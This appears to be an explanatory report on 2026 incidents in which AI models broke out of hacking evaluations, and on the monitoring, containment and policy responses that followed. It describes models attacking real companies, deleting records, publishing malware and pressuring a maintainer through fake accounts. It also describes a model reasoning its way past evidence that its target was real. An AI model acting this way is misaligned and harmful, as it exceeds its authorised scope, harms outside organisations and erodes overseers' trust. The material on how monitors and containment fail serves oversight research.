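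Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth incident, from January, became known in August.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a made-up scenario and retrieve hidden information. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the test machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. As is normal in such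 tests, Anthropic had left off the safeguards against hacking that it puts on its released models.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library of Python programs; 15 real systems installed it, and the model used one system's credentials to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation and continued |
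| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

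### How Anthropic judged its models

In July Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they could arguably have assumed that anything they reached was part of the exercise. In September, after a closer study, Anthropic instead found that the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

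Mythos 5 worried the company most. Early in its run, the model wrote that if it were on the real internet, publishing the malicious software would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then persuaded itself that it wasn't, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged the environment.

Anthropic tested this reasoning by restarting the model partway through the run and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5 that had not seen the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the original model's conclusion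 was due in good part to its goal of finishing the task, not just to confusing evidence.

The internal research model seemed to have behaved best, but that may have been luck. In July Anthropic had found it somewhat encouraging that this model, its newest, stopped without prompting once it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran parts of the transcript, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 had assumed that it was allowed to attack the company it found, and it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

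Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. It considers the incidents serious but not a new kind of misalignment, because it had seen milder versions of both faults before. But its pre-release tests had not shown that the faults could be this severe.

The three incidents from July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor guide to how the models behave when they have the chance to do harm, because most runs never gave them that chance. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise that Mythos 5 could not solve within its permitted limits, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated,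 so it is hard to know what they would do to a real company.

### Restriction, monitoring and motives

Restriction failed in different ways at different organisations. Everyone at Anthropic believed a barrier was in place when there was none, while OpenAI's models broke through a barrier that did exist. AISI had an incident in July after it deliberately gave agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

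Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos similarly thought OpenAI's breach was mainly a failure of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's cases and argues that the basic security practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome. This is convincing for Anthropic, where somebody needed to check whether the machines could reach the internet. It fits AISI's case less well because, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, the model in that test was meant to have internet access. The outcome there depended on how the model used that access, which people can govern only by watching the model or by being able to rely on its behaviour.

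Monitoring was the weakest of the three safeguards in Anthropic's incidents. Nobody was reviewing the logs in real time, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, as Stan notes in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (2026). Anthropic missed it in its July search and found it only while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

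Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, this review would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. But the result relies on one version of Claude to judge others, and the first scan was designed to find only one kind of incident. An outside check is therefore valuable, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks.

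Anthropic also tested its newer safeguards on the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, though some other safeguards would have missed a case.

The incidents are poor evidence of scheming, because the models were trying to do what the exercise asked and left a full record of how they did it. They do support one practical argument for control, that a company needs reliable limits even if it doubts that its models have hostile aims. A barrier designed for a hostile model would also have stopped a reckless one. But finding four incidents in logs that no model had tried to falsify does not show that a search would find deliberate sabotage, since a hostile model would have had reason to hide what it had done.

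Motives were also hard to establish after the fact, even with complete transcripts. Anthropic wrote in September that it should not have made strong claims in July about what Claude believed when its only evidence was Claude's own statements. AISI holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected, and it investigated the alignment failures separately from the environment.

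AISI also paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Monitorability

A monitor's effectiveness is limited by the evidence it receives. Researchers call the quality of that evidence monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. They can examine its actions, outputs and any other available evidence.

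AISI wants monitoring to detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the number of unpaid bills on its books. Deleting paid bills by accident would be a mistake, and using a manager's password without permission would be an unauthorised action. The agent might also mark unpaid bills as paid, an unapproved strategy in which each step might look permissible on its own. To detect that strategy, a monitor would need to understand what the agent was trying to achieve.

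Agents need more monitoring as their access and the stakes of their work increase. AISI's examples of high-stakes settings are critical national infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research. In safety research, an undetected fault could also affect the methods people use to check later systems.

The reasoning that many models write out before they act is one of the most useful sources of evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI and Redwood Research, calls this a unique opportunity because overseers can read the reasoning and look for an intention to misbehave. It also warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile. Even readable reasoning can mislead, as when Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and Anthropic at first took this at face value.

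Developers could lose this evidence without intending to. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that technical and commercial pressures could make a model's reasoning impossible to monitor. Some of the pressure comes from safety work such as process supervision, in which developers reward a model for good reasoning as well as good answers. This may make the model safer, but training a model on how its reasoning looks may also make that reasoning less informative to overseers. The brief accepts that process supervision may still turn out to be the right choice.

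New designs could also let models do more of their thinking without writing anything a person can read. In September 2026 Redwood Research proposed that companies publish independently verified reports on how much of this hidden step-by-step computation their models can do. The reports would cover every general-purpose internal model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including unreleased prototypes. Interviews with employees, and a way for them to report false statements, might be enough for an outside evaluator to verify the reports without seeing a model's design. This seems a modest request, because a company could comply without giving up a design that works well. Everyone else would learn how quickly models were moving away from reasoning that people can read.

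AISI has begun to measure the decline. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) drew on expert interviews to explain how the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without intervention. The December report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added results from AISI's tests of new models. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. A company should therefore not assume that a monitor that worked on last year's model will work equally well on the next one, though the results do not mean that monitors have stopped working.

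### Containing agents and controlling them

After the summer's incidents, developers moved quickly to lock down their systems. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that this is only part of the solution. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a security policy non-profit, Verma says that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that nobody can contain or control what they cannot see.

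Containment limits where an agent can go. Control, in Verma's sense, also requires people to know what the agent is doing. In Anthropic's January incident, for example, the company thought its model was contained and, because nobody was watching, did not learn otherwise until August. Containment is also of limited use for agents that do real work, such as booking travel or repairing a company's software. These agents have to reach outside systems, and a barrier cannot block harmful uses of that access without also blocking proper ones.

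After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. In a second incident, on 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed and contacted another company's chatbot. In response, OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced stronger containment in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Its most capable models would now train without live internet access, using a stored copy of the web (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026). OpenAI said this was the responsible choice given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and that it intends to keep the restriction until it has better protections. With the new measures in place,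 it resumed internal use of its most advanced systems and reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

Even this training environment is not completely sealed. The company has to leave a few outside connections open for measurements, logs and checks on users' identities. Restriction and monitoring can therefore conflict, since these connections exist partly to monitor what happens inside.

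OpenAI also used hundreds of billions of tokens to have its strongest models try to break through the new barriers. The models found weaknesses, and OpenAI contributed fixes to several widely used open-source projects. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past the barriers, but that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. The claim about catching every attempt is most informative for these exercises, because OpenAI ordered the attempts and knew to look for them. In ordinary training, a company can count only the attempts it notices, so it can't tell from that count whether it missed any.

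OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Monitoring could then keep pace with much larger amounts of AI work, but people would need some reason to trust the defending models.

The October decision covers models in development. OpenAI notes that its research settings differ from the settings where customers use its released models, and many customers want agents that can use the live web. Training offline may also have a drawback, since a stored copy of the web goes out of date and cannot respond to an agent as a live website would. Anthropic faces a similar choice in testing, where realistic exercises show more about what a model can do. It has recently turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

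Roger suggested in 2024 that an untrusted model could also be restricted by removing its dangerous capabilities. This would not have suited the tests in which Anthropic's and AISI's incidents occurred, because those tests were meant to measure hacking ability. It might help with an agent that does ordinary office work, which seldom needs to know how to break into computers, but much less with one that writes software.

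### Britain's call for human control

By autumn the British government was treating these problems as a matter for international policy. In a speech at the United Nations on 22 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute thought this urgent because AI progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and dangers were appearing earlier, while models were still in development. AISI plans to work out good practice with the companies rather than impose requirements itself, and that practice may later become the basis for formal standards.

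On 30 November Burnham went further and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The agreement would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

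A promise to keep humans in control means little unless somebody can check it, so the parts about disclosure and independent checks may matter most. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, and Anthropic chose to publish those it found. A company that did not look would have nothing to report, even under a duty to disclose incidents, unless it also had a duty to monitor.
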